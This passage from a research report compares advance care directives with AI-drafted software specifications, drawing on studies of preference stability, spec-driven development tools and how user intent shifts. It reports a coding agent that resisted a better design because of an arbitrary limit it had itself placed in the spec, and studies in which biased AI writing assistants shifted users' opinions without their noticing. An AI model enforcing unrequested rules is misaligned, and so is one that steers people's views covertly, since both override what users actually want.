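Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were more stable among people who had done advance care planning, which means discussing future care, choosing someone to make decisions, and usually recording the results. In *Stability of Older Adults' Preferences for Life-Sustaining Medical Treatment* (Ditto, Smucker and colleagues, 2003), 332 older adults answered questions about four treatments in nine imagined illnesses, three times over two years. Answers were also more stable among those who had already completed a directive.

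Writing may have made people's wishes firmer, or people with firm wishes may have been more likely to write them down. People may also remember what they wrote and repeat it, even if their wishes have since changed.

The largest study of people with directives can't separate these explanations, because it included no one without a directive. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed 5,726 people in the Netherlands for six years. Most belonged to Right to Die-NL, an association that supplies documents for refusing treatment and requesting euthanasia. The rest belonged to a Christian patients' association whose standard document rejects both futile treatment and euthanasia. Every year and a half, the researchers asked members whether they had experienced a major event, such as an illness or a death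 in the family, and if so, whether their wishes had changed. Each time, 97% to 98% of those who answered said their wishes were the same or stronger.

These figures are remarkably high, and selection probably explains much of that. Only 7% of Dutch people had a directive, and these respondents had joined an association with a definite position on how life should end. The question was also easy to answer with "no." Most of the other studies asked people about their wishes again and compared the answers, whereas van Wijmen and colleagues asked people to judge for themselves whether their wishes had changed. In the same surveys, 6% to 10% of the Right to Die-NL members who had been through such an event had altered their directive or written a new one, about two or three times as many as reported a change of mind or doubts. Some may only have updated a name or added a document.

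Research on American doctors suggests a further explanation, related to what people ask for. The Johns Hopkins Precursors Study follows people who graduated from the university's medical school between 1948 and 1964. Medical Xpress' *End-of-life preferences appear to remain stable as health declines* (2008) reports that 818 of them said in 1999 and again in 2002 which of ten treatments they would want after brain damage that left them unable to speak or recognise people. The share who wanted most of the treatments hardly changed, from 12% in 1999 to 14% in 2002. But only 41% of the doctors who wanted most treatments in 1999 still did in 2002. By these percentages, roughly 60 people left that group and 75 joined it.

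Doctors without a directive were about twice as likely as those with one to move into the group that wanted most treatments, which makes directive holders look steadier. But Gallo, Abshire and colleagues, in *Advance directives, medical conditions, and preferences for end-of-life care among physicians*, analysed 12 years of answers from the same study and found that, among doctors who already wanted most treatments, those without a directive were less likely to change their minds.

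Both results make sense if having a directive is associated with wanting less treatment rather than with stability itself. People mainly use directives to refuse treatment, and Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals are generally more stable than acceptances. So comparing people with and without directives partly means comparing refusals with acceptances. A fairer comparison would match people who started with the same wish.

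Random assignment would deal with this problem and also spread people with firm views evenly between the groups. Murali and colleagues found three trials in which some patients went through advance care planning between assessments. Planning had no significant effect on how many patients changed their preferences in any of the three. A fourth trial compared two kinds of planning and found no difference. Across the 15 better studies in the review, those with planning between assessments found about 20 percentage points more change than those without (95% confidence interval −1 to 41), whereas one would expect less change if planning made wishes firmer.

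None of these trials isolated the effect of writing, because planning also involves conversations that might unsettle one patient and reassure another. They also studied seriously ill people, whose circumstances change quickly. Even so, there is little evidence that writing a directive stabilizes a person's wishes, apart from the comparison between people who chose to write one and people who didn't. Most of the difference between those groups probably existed before anyone wrote a directive.

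### Changing one's mind without noticing

People would have to remember what they wrote in order to stick to it. In *False Memories for End-of-Life Decisions*, Sharman, Garry and colleagues (2008) asked older adults which treatments they would want if they were seriously ill, and asked again about a year later. Participants then tried to recall their original answers. For about three quarters of the decisions they had changed, they wrongly remembered giving their current answer the first time. The relatives and friends they had chosen to speak for them missed 86% of the changes.

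People seem to infer what they said before from what they think now. This makes it less likely that directive holders' wishes stay stable because they are trying to be consistent with what they wrote, unless they reread their documents before an interview. The Dutch figures may also understate change. If people notice only one change in four, the 3% or so who reported a change or a doubt could represent about 12% whose wishes had changed. This estimate is rough because the two studies asked different people different questions, and the Dutch participants had a document at home they could check.

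A patient who misremembers her directive as matching her current wishes has no reason to update it. Her husband also believes that it matches them. If a doctor asks whether she is still happy with her directive, she will sincerely say yes, because she doesn't remember what it actually says.

### Imagining dementia

A healthy person who decides in advance to refuse treatment if they develop dementia is relying on their idea of what dementia is like. In *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, Volhard, Jessen and colleagues (2018) tested what happens if that idea changes. They recruited 278 women aged 19 to 89 in and around Bonn and described five emergencies, such as pneumonia that would be fatal without antibiotics. Women who imagined facing these with advanced dementia were less willing to accept treatment than women who imagined being physically frail but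 mentally well.

The 185 women in the dementia group then watched one of two films, assigned at random. Both lasted six and a half minutes and used scenes from the same documentary about the same woman. One showed her struggling with everyday tasks while relatives described in a voice-over what she had lost. The other showed her doing things she could still do. Women who saw the second film were afterwards more willing to accept treatment. The difference was 0.45 standard deviations, which means that a typical woman in that group was more willing than about two thirds of the women in the other group.

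The films clearly changed the women's answers for only two of the emergencies, the pneumonia and an aneurysm that needed surgery. In both, treatment could restore the patient's physical health, and the women had been undecided on average beforehand. They had been more negative from the start about a feeding tube, chemotherapy and artificial feeding in a coma, and the films had no reliable effect on those answers. Pre-ticked boxes also left most patients' goals unchanged.

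The second round of questions asked the women what they would want if they lived in circumstances like those in the film, so the two groups were imagining different lives. Their answers therefore don't show that the films created their wishes. A woman could hold one steady view, such as "treat me as long as I still enjoy my days," and reach opposite decisions depending on the circumstances each film showed. A directive that says only "no antibiotics if I have dementia" leaves out the condition her decision depended on.

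The experiment had no neutral film, so it doesn't show which of the two films changed people's answers, and neither film is obviously the accurate one. Volhard and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasted. It may have been larger than they measured, since the women could remember their earlier answers and may have wanted to seem consistent.

Other research suggests that choices made after watching a video can last at least a few weeks. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* reviews three studies by Angelo Volandes and colleagues, including a randomized trial with 200 older patients. Their video showed a woman with dementia who could not communicate, walk or feed herself. Patients who saw it were more likely to choose comfort care and less likely to have changed their preference six weeks later. This is better evidence that a procedure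 can make wishes firmer than the directive trials provide, but the patients' preferences may have been stable because they all remembered the same image. Nobody seems to have tested whether a more hopeful film, like Volhard's, would produce equally stable choices away from comfort care.

Videos also affect people who are already ill. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* includes a trial by El-Jawahri and colleagues with 246 hospital patients who had advanced heart failure. All heard a description of the possible goals of care, and half also watched a six-minute video and received a checklist. In the video group, 68% chose to forgo CPR, compared with 35% of the others. The video group also scored better on a knowledge test. If patients had overestimated what CPR can do, the video group's choices may be closer to what they want. Marking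 a box on a form doesn't teach patients what CPR involves. But a video's maker has to choose which scenes to show, and that choice may also influence what patients decide.

### Whether documents change care

Even a directive that matches what a patient wants may not affect her care. Palliative care specialists Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) argue in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* that this is usually the case. Meier and Morrison told KFF Health News' *Navigating Aging* that decades of effort to get people to plan had not achieved the hoped-for results.

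They base their case on two large reviews, which found no link between planning and care that matched patients' goals, and on five later trials. The trials covered 1,117 cancer patients, 12,479 nursing home residents, 759 older people in primary care, 515 seriously ill outpatients and 282 people with heart failure. None found a meaningful difference in patients' quality of life, use of health care or whether their care matched their goals.

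The study of 515 outpatients doesn't belong on this list of trials. In it, Halpern and colleagues compared directives with different boxes already ticked. Every group received a directive, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none. The other four trials are enough for a strong case, especially against the claim that planning transforms care on average.

Morrison and colleagues explain the failure by listing eight things that all have to go right. The patient has to know what she would want in a situation she can only imagine, and a clinician has to draw it out of her and record it. Years later, her wishes must still be the same, and the document or her chosen surrogate (the person who decides for her) must be available. The surrogate then has to decide as she would have, and the doctors have to read the document and honour it. The hospital also has to be able to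 provide the care. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all eight would work only 43% of the time.

Some of these steps often fail. Among members of the Dutch cohort who answered every survey, only 42% of those from Right to Die-NL and 28% of those from the Christian association had discussed their directive with their GP in six years. Morrison and colleagues add that directives are often too vague to apply or too specific to fit the case, and that doctors and families misread them. A directive can also replace a conversation that should have happened. During the COVID-19 pandemic, overwhelmed hospitals made some decisions from the documents without talking to patients or their surrogates.

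The null results don't show which step failed, so they provide little evidence about whether the documents captured what people wanted. A directive might have recorded a patient's wishes perfectly but never been read. Whether care matches a patient's goals is also very hard to measure, because by the time it matters, the patient usually can't say what her goals are. If researchers use her last recorded answer as the standard, and she has since changed her mind without recording it, they will count it as a success when doctors follow the old answer and as a failure when doctors correctly depart from it.

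Observational research is more favourable. In *Advance Directives and Outcomes of Surrogate Decision Making before Death*, Silveira, Kim and Langa (2010) found that most older Americans who had asked for limited or comfort care in a living will received it. But few people had asked for anything else, and many of these patients might have received the same care without a document. The researchers also relied on relatives to report patients' wishes after the death, and relatives' memories of such wishes are unreliable.

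Rebecca Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling wrote a response to Morrison and colleagues. Sudore also co-wrote one of the two reviews that the critics rely on. Besides the disappointing results for care, that review found that planning often left people more satisfied with communication and surrogates less distressed. Those benefits are real, but they don't depend on the document being right. A daughter may feel much better having written instructions to follow, even if her mother would now have wanted something else.

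Other defenders think the failures can be fixed. *The development and feasibility study of Multidisciplinary Timely Undertaken Advance Care Planning* proposes that clinicians take part in the planning conversation and record the context of a patient's wishes along with the wishes. This fits the Swedish finding that reasons last longer than choices, but it would fix only some of the eight steps. *Advances in End-of-Life Care in Canada*, a January 2026 review for cancer nurses, still states that planning brings care closer to patients' priorities, but it cites national nursing guidelines for this rather than a trial.

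Critics and defenders of advance care planning are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. When GeriPal, a podcast on geriatrics and palliative care, brought them together, the hosts were surprised by how much the two sides agreed on. Morrison and colleagues still want people to appoint a surrogate in advance and clinicians to get better at discussing decisions as they arise. In the Catholic Health Association's *Plea to rethink advance care planning draws praise and criticism*, Meier also said that health systems should reward ongoing conversations and lasting relationships between patients and clinicians.

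Surrogates often don't know what the patient wants, and a directive may not tell them. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) reports a randomized trial in which some surrogates read the patient's directive, or discussed it with the patient, before predicting which treatments the patient would choose. They predicted no more accurately than surrogates who had seen no directive. Still, a surrogate can ask the doctor what has changed since the patient signed the directive and take the answer into account.

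## Who supplies the content of a specification for an AI agent

A patient with a printed directive at least marks the boxes herself, but in spec-first work an AI agent usually writes the whole document from a short request, and the person then reads some or all of it. Many sentences in the spec therefore begin as the agent's guesses, under headings from a template.

### From a request to finished code

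Spec Kit is a free toolkit from GitHub, a company that hosts software projects. The *Quick Start Guide* demonstrates the toolkit with Taskify, an invented product that a small team would use to track its work. At each step the person types a command, sometimes followed by a few sentences, and the agent writes something that the next step builds on.

| Step | What the person supplies for Taskify | What the agent writes |
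|---|---|---|
| Ground rules | Four short sentences, such as "All user inputs must be validated" | A set of principles for the project |
| Request | A 43-word description | The specification |
| Clarification | A topic to focus on, then answers | Questions, then changes to the spec |
| Plan | The technologies to use | The technical design |
| Checklist | Ticks | The items to tick |
| Tasks | Only the commands | A list of tasks, and a report of any conflicts between the documents |
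| Code | Only the commands | The software, and a list of anything still missing |

The spec's headings come from a template supplied by GitHub, but GitHub's *Reference* explains that an organisation can substitute its own, so the headings may reflect an employer's priorities. Under Spec Kit's instructions, the agent should make informed guesses about anything the person did not mention, based on context and industry standards. It should mark points as needing clarification only in limited circumstances, such as when no reasonable default exists, and only up to a set maximum.

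People who want to be asked can run a separate command, GitHub's *speckit-clarify*, which instructs the agent to ask them up to five questions and write the answers into the spec. The agent recommends an answer to most of the questions, and the person can accept it by typing "yes." A recommended answer resembles a pre-ticked box, except that the person still has to accept it. The guesses the agent makes without asking are closer to a true default, because they stand unless someone notices them. GitHub's shorter path for smaller features skips the questions. If Ruth took that path and never mentioned who can see what, the agent would choose a rule for her, probably the usual one for budgeting apps, and she might never think about the coffee.

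People can also approve a spec without much thought. Spec Kit has no signature or waiting period, so in effect the person approves the spec by typing the next command, though the agent asks before it starts coding if any checklist items are unticked. At the end, the agent compares the code with the spec, the plan and the tasks, and adds tasks for anything missing. A wrong guess in the spec would pass that comparison, because the code would match it.

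Amazon's tool, Kiro, follows much the same order. In its *Requirements-First Workflow*, Kiro turns a prompt into a list of requirements, and the person reviews them, adds missing cases and confirms. Kiro then writes a design and a task list, with a review after each. In one example from its launch, the person types "Add a review system for products," and Kiro produces user stories (short statements of what a user wants to do) about viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews. The agent added filtering without being asked. Most people who want reviews would probably be glad of it, so this may well be completion. For well-understood features, Kiro offers a mode that generates all three documents without stopping for approval.

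### The case for writing the spec first

In GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the post that launched Spec Kit, the agent writes most of the specification, while the person steers and verifies. GitHub argues that a request like "add photo sharing to my app" leaves potentially thousands of requirements unstated, so the agent has to guess them. Without a spec, it makes those guesses in the code, where the person may not find the wrong ones until late in the work. A spec puts the guesses into plain language before anything depends on them, when the person can correct one by editing a single sentence.

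This argument is strong despite worries about manufacture. Ruth's app will have some rule about who sees which purchases, whether or not anyone writes it down. If she skipped the spec, the rule would still come from the procedure, and she would be less likely to notice. Delimarsky (2025) similarly argues in *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* that when teams don't decide in advance what they are building and why, the code becomes the specification by default, and code is a poor medium for negotiating requirements.

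There is also some evidence that agents work better from a spec. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSFOUNDRY*, built a system in which agents write and follow detailed specifications for operating systems. On 11 bug fixes in Linux, the system was 1.8 times as accurate as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. But it also had a specialised reviewing agent, a store of knowledge about operating systems and its own testing environment, so the gain can't be attributed to the specs alone. What counts as fixing a bug in Linux is also much clearer than what counts as a good budgeting app for Ruth.

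GitHub's argument holds only if the person reads the draft closely enough to catch the guesses they disagree with. Otherwise, an agent that follows the spec will implement the wrong guesses along with the right ones.

### What people do with their specs

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest study of how people use these tools, *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had released their own spec tool, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also collected 470,795 spec files from public GitHub projects and looked closely at 266 active and popular projects.

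Nearly all the interviewees had agents draft their specs, then reviewed the result; the interviewees supplied the intent. The main exception was the most uncertain work, for which three interviewees wrote specs themselves. The median Spec Kit spec in the 266 projects had 1,286 words, about 30 times as many as the Taskify request. Real requests may be longer than this tutorial example, and people add text when they answer questions or edit the draft, but the agent probably still wrote most of the words.

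Of the 13 interviewees who had not made a tool themselves, only three read their specs in full. Six skimmed them or read parts, and four mainly left the review to other agents. The toolmakers were somewhat more careful, with four of the eight reading everything. People who read specs in full typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed them together, so how much someone reads may depend more on the workplace than on the person.

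Reading only part of a specification can be sensible. One toolmaker pointed out that the problem statement, the key decisions and the acceptance conditions express what the person wants, while much of the rest is background for the agent. But Ruth can safely skip a table of database fields only if the decisions she cares about are in the parts she reads, and a rule about who can see her purchases could easily be in that table.

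Agarwal and colleagues are more worried about people who hand the review to another agent, which they say "removes the one point where a person decides what the system should do." That is slightly too strong, since the person also made some decisions in the original request, but it seems right for everything the request left open.

The projects on GitHub contain few signs that people discussed their specs. Of the spec files, 98.3% had edits from only one person. People started a comment thread on a spec in 31 of the 266 projects, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to particular lines. Some teams may have discussed their specs in meetings or elsewhere, and the GitHub data don't show how closely anyone read them.

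The template's influence is clearest in the headings. The table shows how often three kinds of document used a heading associated with their tool.

| Type of document | Heading | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSpec, description of an existing feature | Requirements | 81% |
| OpenSpec, description of a change | Added requirements | 83% |
| Conductor | Acceptance criteria | 87% |

Half of the Spec Kit specs kept the label "(mandatory)" from the template. Headings also tended to differ between types of document. Of the 40 headings that appeared in most files of at least one type, 30 were that common in only one of the 13 types. Specs with the same headings can still differ in content, since people can fit an unusual concern under an ordinary heading. But the business students who left out half of their own objectives needed prompts to think of the missing ones, and most specs seem to contain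 only the prompts that the tool's designers chose.

People follow the templates' headings more closely than their purpose. Users of both OpenSpec and Spec Kit are supposed to describe what the software should do and leave out how to build it. Yet 77.6% of specs included implementation detail, and in 58.2% it filled at least a section, according to estimates from an AI model that judged 1,000 sampled documents. Interviewees said they added detail when they doubted that the agent could manage a task, or when it lacked knowledge that only their team had. Agents may have added some too, since they did most of the drafting, but the study can't show how much. Either way, a reader who finds a privacy rule next to a choice of database can't tell from the spec which one the owner cares about.

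### Wants that nobody had

In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), the software engineer Böckeler describes asking Kiro to fix a small bug. Kiro produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. One story began, "As a developer, I want the transformation function to handle edge cases gracefully." Most developers would agree that software should handle unusual cases, so the sentence isn't exactly false, but it presents as a personal wish something that nobody had wished for. It is also hard to object to, which may be why such sentences survive review. This was one person's trial in September 2025, and the tools have changed since.

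An unneeded sentence in a specification can have consequences later. A WiLine article describes a Spec Kit user named Punnen, who started from GitHub's own example and changed it lightly. The spec came to include a numerical limit that was only a guess. When Punnen later proposed a better design, the agent objected that it would exceed the limit, and dropped the objection only when pressed directly. Punnen concluded that the only obstacle had been "an arbitrary number the spec itself produced."

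This resembles the case of Ruth's 10%, except that Ruth typed the number herself. The account is second-hand and describes a single project, so it can't show how often this happens, but it shows how a guess gains authority. Once the number was in the document, the agent treated it as something Punnen had asked for. Some adopters encourage this. GEICO's *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* recommends following the spec when it disagrees with the code.

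### Whether drafting clarifies what people want

Some of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said that working on a spec helped them understand their own aims. Four said it made their thinking or intent clearer, and five others said that reading the agent's draft exposed gaps in what they had decided. One toolmaker reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?" The other 12 may not have disagreed, since the interviewer followed up a theme only if the person raised it. A few people found putting their intent into words burdensome, and some preferred to build a rough version first when they had only a vague idea.

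These reports don't show whether writing a specification captured, completed or manufactured the interviewees' goals, because all three could feel like clarity. In the choice blindness experiments, people defended answers they had never given, which is a reason not to rely on that feeling. The interviewees were also volunteers with an interest in the method, and some were describing tools they had made.

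The benefits for the software are uncertain too. Most interviewees thought that specs made agents more reliable, but they could not separate the effect of specs from improvements in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit that compared specs with direct prompting wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Its runs with specs typically used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and took about twice as long.

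Agarwal and colleagues suggest an explanation that would fit this mixed evidence. The benefit may come more from the developer working out what they want before handing over the task than from the agent having a spec. If so, any exercise that makes people plan first should help about as much, including the planning modes many coding agents already have.

This explanation could be right for people who answer the agent's questions and argue with its draft, even though agents do most of the drafting. Several interviewees said their ideas became clearer while doing this. Someone who types two sentences and skims the result has not put much into words. The explanation also predicts that people who delegate the review would gain much less, but there are too few interviews to check that.

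The interviews offer weak evidence that people should write the acceptance conditions and tests in a spec themselves. Eleven of the 21 interviewees set or checked the conditions for accepting the work, or defined or reviewed the tests. Only two of those 11 described checking the software as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. This difference could have many causes. For example, people with simpler projects may find it easier to say in advance what would count as success.

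### An experiment with a withheld spec

To test their explanation, Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment in which three groups work on the same tasks. The first group would write a spec and give it to the agent, the second would write a spec that the agent never sees, and the third would write no spec. If agents benefit from having the document, the first group should get better software than the second. If the benefit comes from working out one's goals, the second group should still do better than the third, because people who had written a spec would give clearer instructions and spot mistakes sooner.

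They leave this for future research and suggest repeating it with different models. In that research, people would have to write the specs themselves, or at least draft them with a different agent from the one doing the task, since an agent can't easily ignore a document it has just drafted. The group without a spec would also need something else to do for the same length of time. Otherwise, a good result when the spec is withheld from the agent might only show that it helps to spend half an hour thinking about the task.

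Even a clear result would not show where the goals came from. Writing could improve the software by bringing out what people already wanted or by giving them definite goals they would not otherwise have had, and an agent can aim at either. To tell these apart, researchers would need to measure people's goals before and after writing. For example, they could have Ruth choose between pairs of working budget apps before she writes anything, again when she has finished her spec, and once more after a month of using her own app.

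The first measurement would itself make people think about their goals, including those who are meant to write nothing. Researchers could check for this effect by measuring only a random half of each group at the start and comparing the two halves later. They could also vary the draft. Suppose half the couples received a draft spec that let both partners see every purchase, and the other half received one that hid small purchases. If couples later chose working apps that followed the rule in their draft, the draft would have supplied the goal. If most chose the same rule regardless of the draft, they were probably relying on something they already cared about. If their specs differed but their later choices did not, the draft would have changed only the document.

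### AI suggestions and the writer's own views

In a similar experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Those who used the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote without one, and their stated opinions in a survey afterwards also leaned that way. The assistant also influenced the posts of people who took their time, so haste does not fully explain its effect on what people wrote.

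Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this with two preregistered experiments on other social issues, with 2,582 people in total. Attitudes again moved towards the position the AI's suggestions favoured, and most people did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning them, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. The information in the suggestions did not fully account for the change. Writing with the suggestions seems to have shifted attitudes further, which is a less respectable way to change one's mind than learning a good argument.

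Specs differ from these essays in ways that could make suggestions more or less likely to change a person's views. Ruth has probably never thought about most of the questions in her spec, so she has less to weigh against a suggestion than someone with an opinion about social media. But the essay writers were composing sentences as the suggestions appeared. A person who skims a finished draft is less involved, so the draft may determine what the document contains without changing the person's views. A coding agent also hasn't been set up to argue for a side. Its guesses are more likely to follow common practice, which may suit many people but not Ruth.

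The largest difference is that the essay writers didn't have to live with the result. If Ruth dislikes the privacy rule, she will find out as soon as her husband asks about a birthday present. The essay experiments make it plausible that AI drafts change some people's goals, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens or how long the changes last.

### Specs for colleagues and specs for AI

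What people write also depends on who will read it. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 16 professionals at the researchers' own institution. Each chose a project that would take months, such as designing a script-writing tool or planning a home renovation. They spent 20 minutes describing it for a new human colleague and 20 minutes describing it for an AI. The order varied between participants, and they wrote without AI help.

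The specs for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for those written for colleagues. Both kinds usually gave the reasons for the project and said what would count as success. But people left their colleagues room to decide how to reach the goal and sometimes to help define it. One designer wrote to a colleague about a vision the team would "co-define," and a researcher asked whether the colleague agreed with her list. For the AI, all 16 prescribed what it should produce, often in detail. Half told it where to look for information, and about half set conditions under which it had to stop and report.

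People wrote this way because they expected the AI to follow the letter of an instruction and miss its purpose. One engineer worried that an AI told simply to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple. Others expected the AI to proceed even when it was unsure. Petridis and colleagues did not run any of the specs, so the study can't show whether the AI needed so much instruction. Participants also had models of the GPT-5 generation in mind, and people may write less defensively for newer ones.

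The same person therefore produced two different written accounts of one project within an hour. The overall aims were often the same, and much of the extra text concerned how to do the work, so this is not quite a preference reversal. Still, some of the extra lines look like goals. One participant told the AI that the script-writing tool should produce a "standard 5-act story structure." He may have wanted five acts, or he may have specified them only because he did not trust the AI to choose a sensible structure. In the second case, an agent that proposed a better structure would serve his aims by departing from his spec.

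Participants wanted to stop writing like this and have an AI that would question their goals at the start, point out ambiguities and push back on unclear requests, as a good colleague would. Petridis and colleagues suggest the AI could also produce rough drafts of the outcome, so that people can discover what they want by reacting to them. Drafts would help with things that are hard to describe, such as the look of Ruth's app, but they would also give the AI more influence over what she ends up wanting, especially if it showed her only one.

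## How intent changes while the agent works

After Ruth approves the spec, the agent may show her a first version of her app, and she may realize that she wants something the spec leaves out or that a feature she asked for is a nuisance. Her intent, meaning what she wants from the work at a given time, can change while the agent is still following the spec. If she has learned more about what she cares about, her newer goal is probably the better guide. But if she wants the new thing only because the agent happened to build it, the software has manufactured her goal, as the form can.

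### Goals found through action

The philosopher John Dewey argued that people revise their goals as they learn what reaching them involves, rather than settling them first and then looking for the means. He called a goal an "end-in-view", a provisional idea of an outcome that guides what someone does now. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he borrowed a comic story by Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses to get more of it. They want roast pork only after the first fire, and their mistake is to value it without considering the loss of the houses.

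James March, who studied organisations, argued in a 1978 article on bounded rationality that people's goals are often vague and still developing, partly because of what they choose to do. He added that people sometimes act first and work out afterwards what they wanted. Standard theories of choice, by contrast, assume that people can predict what they will want when the results of a decision arrive. March thought that leaving a goal vague could be sensible for someone who expects to have a better one later. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön described a similar process in an architect who draws a plan, sees consequences she did not intend, and changes both the drawing and her idea of the problem.

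In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), the software engineers David Parnas and Paul Clements accept much of this. They say that no real project derives its program step by step from complete requirements, because customers rarely know exactly what they want and developers learn many of the facts only while building. They still recommend writing the documents as if the design had followed from the requirements. Mathematicians likewise publish a tidy proof instead of the muddle that led to it, and newcomers find the tidy version easier to use.

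A document like this is poor evidence of what the customer originally wanted. Suppose Ruth gets the idea of a shared holiday fund from the app's third version, and the agent then adds it to the spec. Anyone who reads the spec later will assume she asked for the fund at the start. Parnas and Clements also want designers to record the alternatives they rejected and why, which would preserve some of the history.

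### A model of growing intent

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, turned the idea that people find their goals by exploring into a formal model, which they use to train AI assistants. At each turn *t* of a conversation, the user has an intent state, *I*ₜ, which is the set of requirements she holds at that point. There is also a set of possible refinements, *R*(*I*ₜ). These are requirements she has not formed yet but could adopt if the conversation brought them up. A reply engages a refinement if it asks about that particular thing or shows an example of it. Her next intent state is the old one plus whatever the reply engaged:

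*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {refinements in *R*(*I*ₜ) that the reply engages}

The user can only ask for things already in her intent state. If she knows she wants a poem about a pet but hasn't thought of a cat, she can't answer the question "what type of pet?" until she sees a cat or someone suggests one. Refinements also go from broad to specific, so "cat" becomes available only once she has settled on "pet."

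Suppose Ruth starts with two requirements: the app must show her grocery money, and she and her husband must share the budget. She might later add refinements, such as keeping small purchases private or catching payments that neither of them recognises. Two assistants respond to the same request with different first drafts.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Each partner has a personal allowance, shown only as a total | One list of payments, with a button to ask "was this you?" |
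| Requirement Ruth adopts | Small purchases stay private | The app helps us catch strange payments |
| Second draft | Hides every purchase under £20 | Alerts both partners to every payment |
| Requirement Ruth adopts | Neither of us sees the other's purchases under £20 | Both of us see everything |

Either way, she is happy with the second draft and stops there. She ends up with opposite rules about privacy in the two cases, even though her values and opening request were the same.

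In the published model, this difference would be temporary. The update rule only adds requirements, so if both conversations went on long enough and both assistants raised everything, Ruth would end up with the same list from each. In this example, the list would contradict itself. Kim and colleagues avoid such conflicts by starting from a finished story, article or drawing. They have an AI model list the requirements it meets, and make those requirements gradually vaguer to produce the simulated user's starting point. Everything the user can come to want is therefore compatible, because it all describes the same finished work. Real people can adopt one rule and lose interest in a conflicting one. To represent that, the model would need a way to drop requirements, and the first draft could then permanently determine the outcome.

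Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of intent and not its construction, so the assistant can bring out only what the simulated user is already disposed to want. In this report's terms, their simulation allows for completion but not manufacture. They add that real users may start with no direction and construct their intent entirely through the interaction, which would give the assistant more influence over it.

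Assistants trained this way generally brought out about 10% more of the simulated users' hidden requirements than the best alternatives did. Part of that advantage comes from the simulator's rules. One untrained model did worse when instructed to help users discover their intent, mostly because it asked open questions, which real people can sometimes answer but the simulated users are designed not to.

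A study in which 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay is a better test, but its results are modest. With the trained assistant, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with special instructions. If the three groups were equal in size, the first two differ by one person. Some participants said that the trained assistant "knew my needs" or had anticipated what they were thinking. They might say this whether the assistant had brought out a wish that was already forming or given them a new one.

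### How often people change direction

Kim and colleagues also checked whether real users only add to their goals, as the model assumes. They found a genuine reversal of preference in 4 of the 75 conversations, or 5.3%. This supports the assumption for short writing tasks, which took about 15 minutes on average. But it doesn't show that users discover goals they already had rather than construct new ones, because someone who happily accepts the assistant's first suggestion wouldn't reverse a preference either.

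*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure from a much larger sample, almost 18,000 recorded sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. An AI model sorted the sessions by the user's behaviour, including a category for "mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through. They accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code that the developer kept and 8.0% of other sessions, which implies roughly 6.6% overall. In one example, a developer asked the agent to hide a command and then decided to remove it altogether.

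This figure is uncertain. Two people independently labelled 90 sessions and agreed on 79% of them, and the AI model matched the agreed human label in 69 of 100 test cases. Because the category is so rare, with errors at that rate the true share could be much higher or lower than reported. The model also had to pick each user's dominant pattern and ignore isolated incidents, so it may have missed people who changed their minds once. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, and the data probably leave out many cases where someone abandoned the work.

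More importantly, the category covers only changes to the overall goal. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects how the agent carries it out. Ruth would probably count as one. She wants a budget app throughout, but after seeing the first version she tells the agent to hide small purchases and drop the savings reminders. She might have wanted those changes all along, or she might have decided on them only a minute earlier. So reversals seem to be rare, but the figure shows very little about how often people develop the details of a goal while the agent works.

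Developers interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work at about half of all turns. But the category for corrections includes both "you changed the wrong file" and "actually, let's do X instead", and only the second need involve a new intention. The timing of the interruptions is more suggestive. Presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Reading a plan apparently prompts people to redirect the work, perhaps because they notice a misunderstanding or realise that they want something else.

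*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (Wittig, Mailach and colleagues, 2026) compared the intentions students stated before chatbot conversations with the prompts they then wrote. The computer science students, who were building a web application over four months, had to choose an intention before each conversation, such as generating code, fixing a bug or asking about a programming language. Two of the researchers read 135 conversations and judged the intention behind every prompt. Only 38.5% of the conversations matched the stated intention throughout.

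The intentions were types of task, so this drift does not necessarily mean that students' goals changed. A student who asks for code and then asks what it means has changed task while pursuing the same goal. Students also could not update their choice without starting a new conversation, where the chatbot would have lost the context.

About a quarter of conversations departed from the stated intention in the first prompt, before the student had seen a reply. Wittig and colleagues suggest that beginners may struggle to decide in advance what they want from an AI model. The menu may also not have matched what they had in mind. Either way, some of the gap between a written goal and later behaviour exists before any work begins, so changes of mind do not explain all of it.

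### Standards that shift with the outputs

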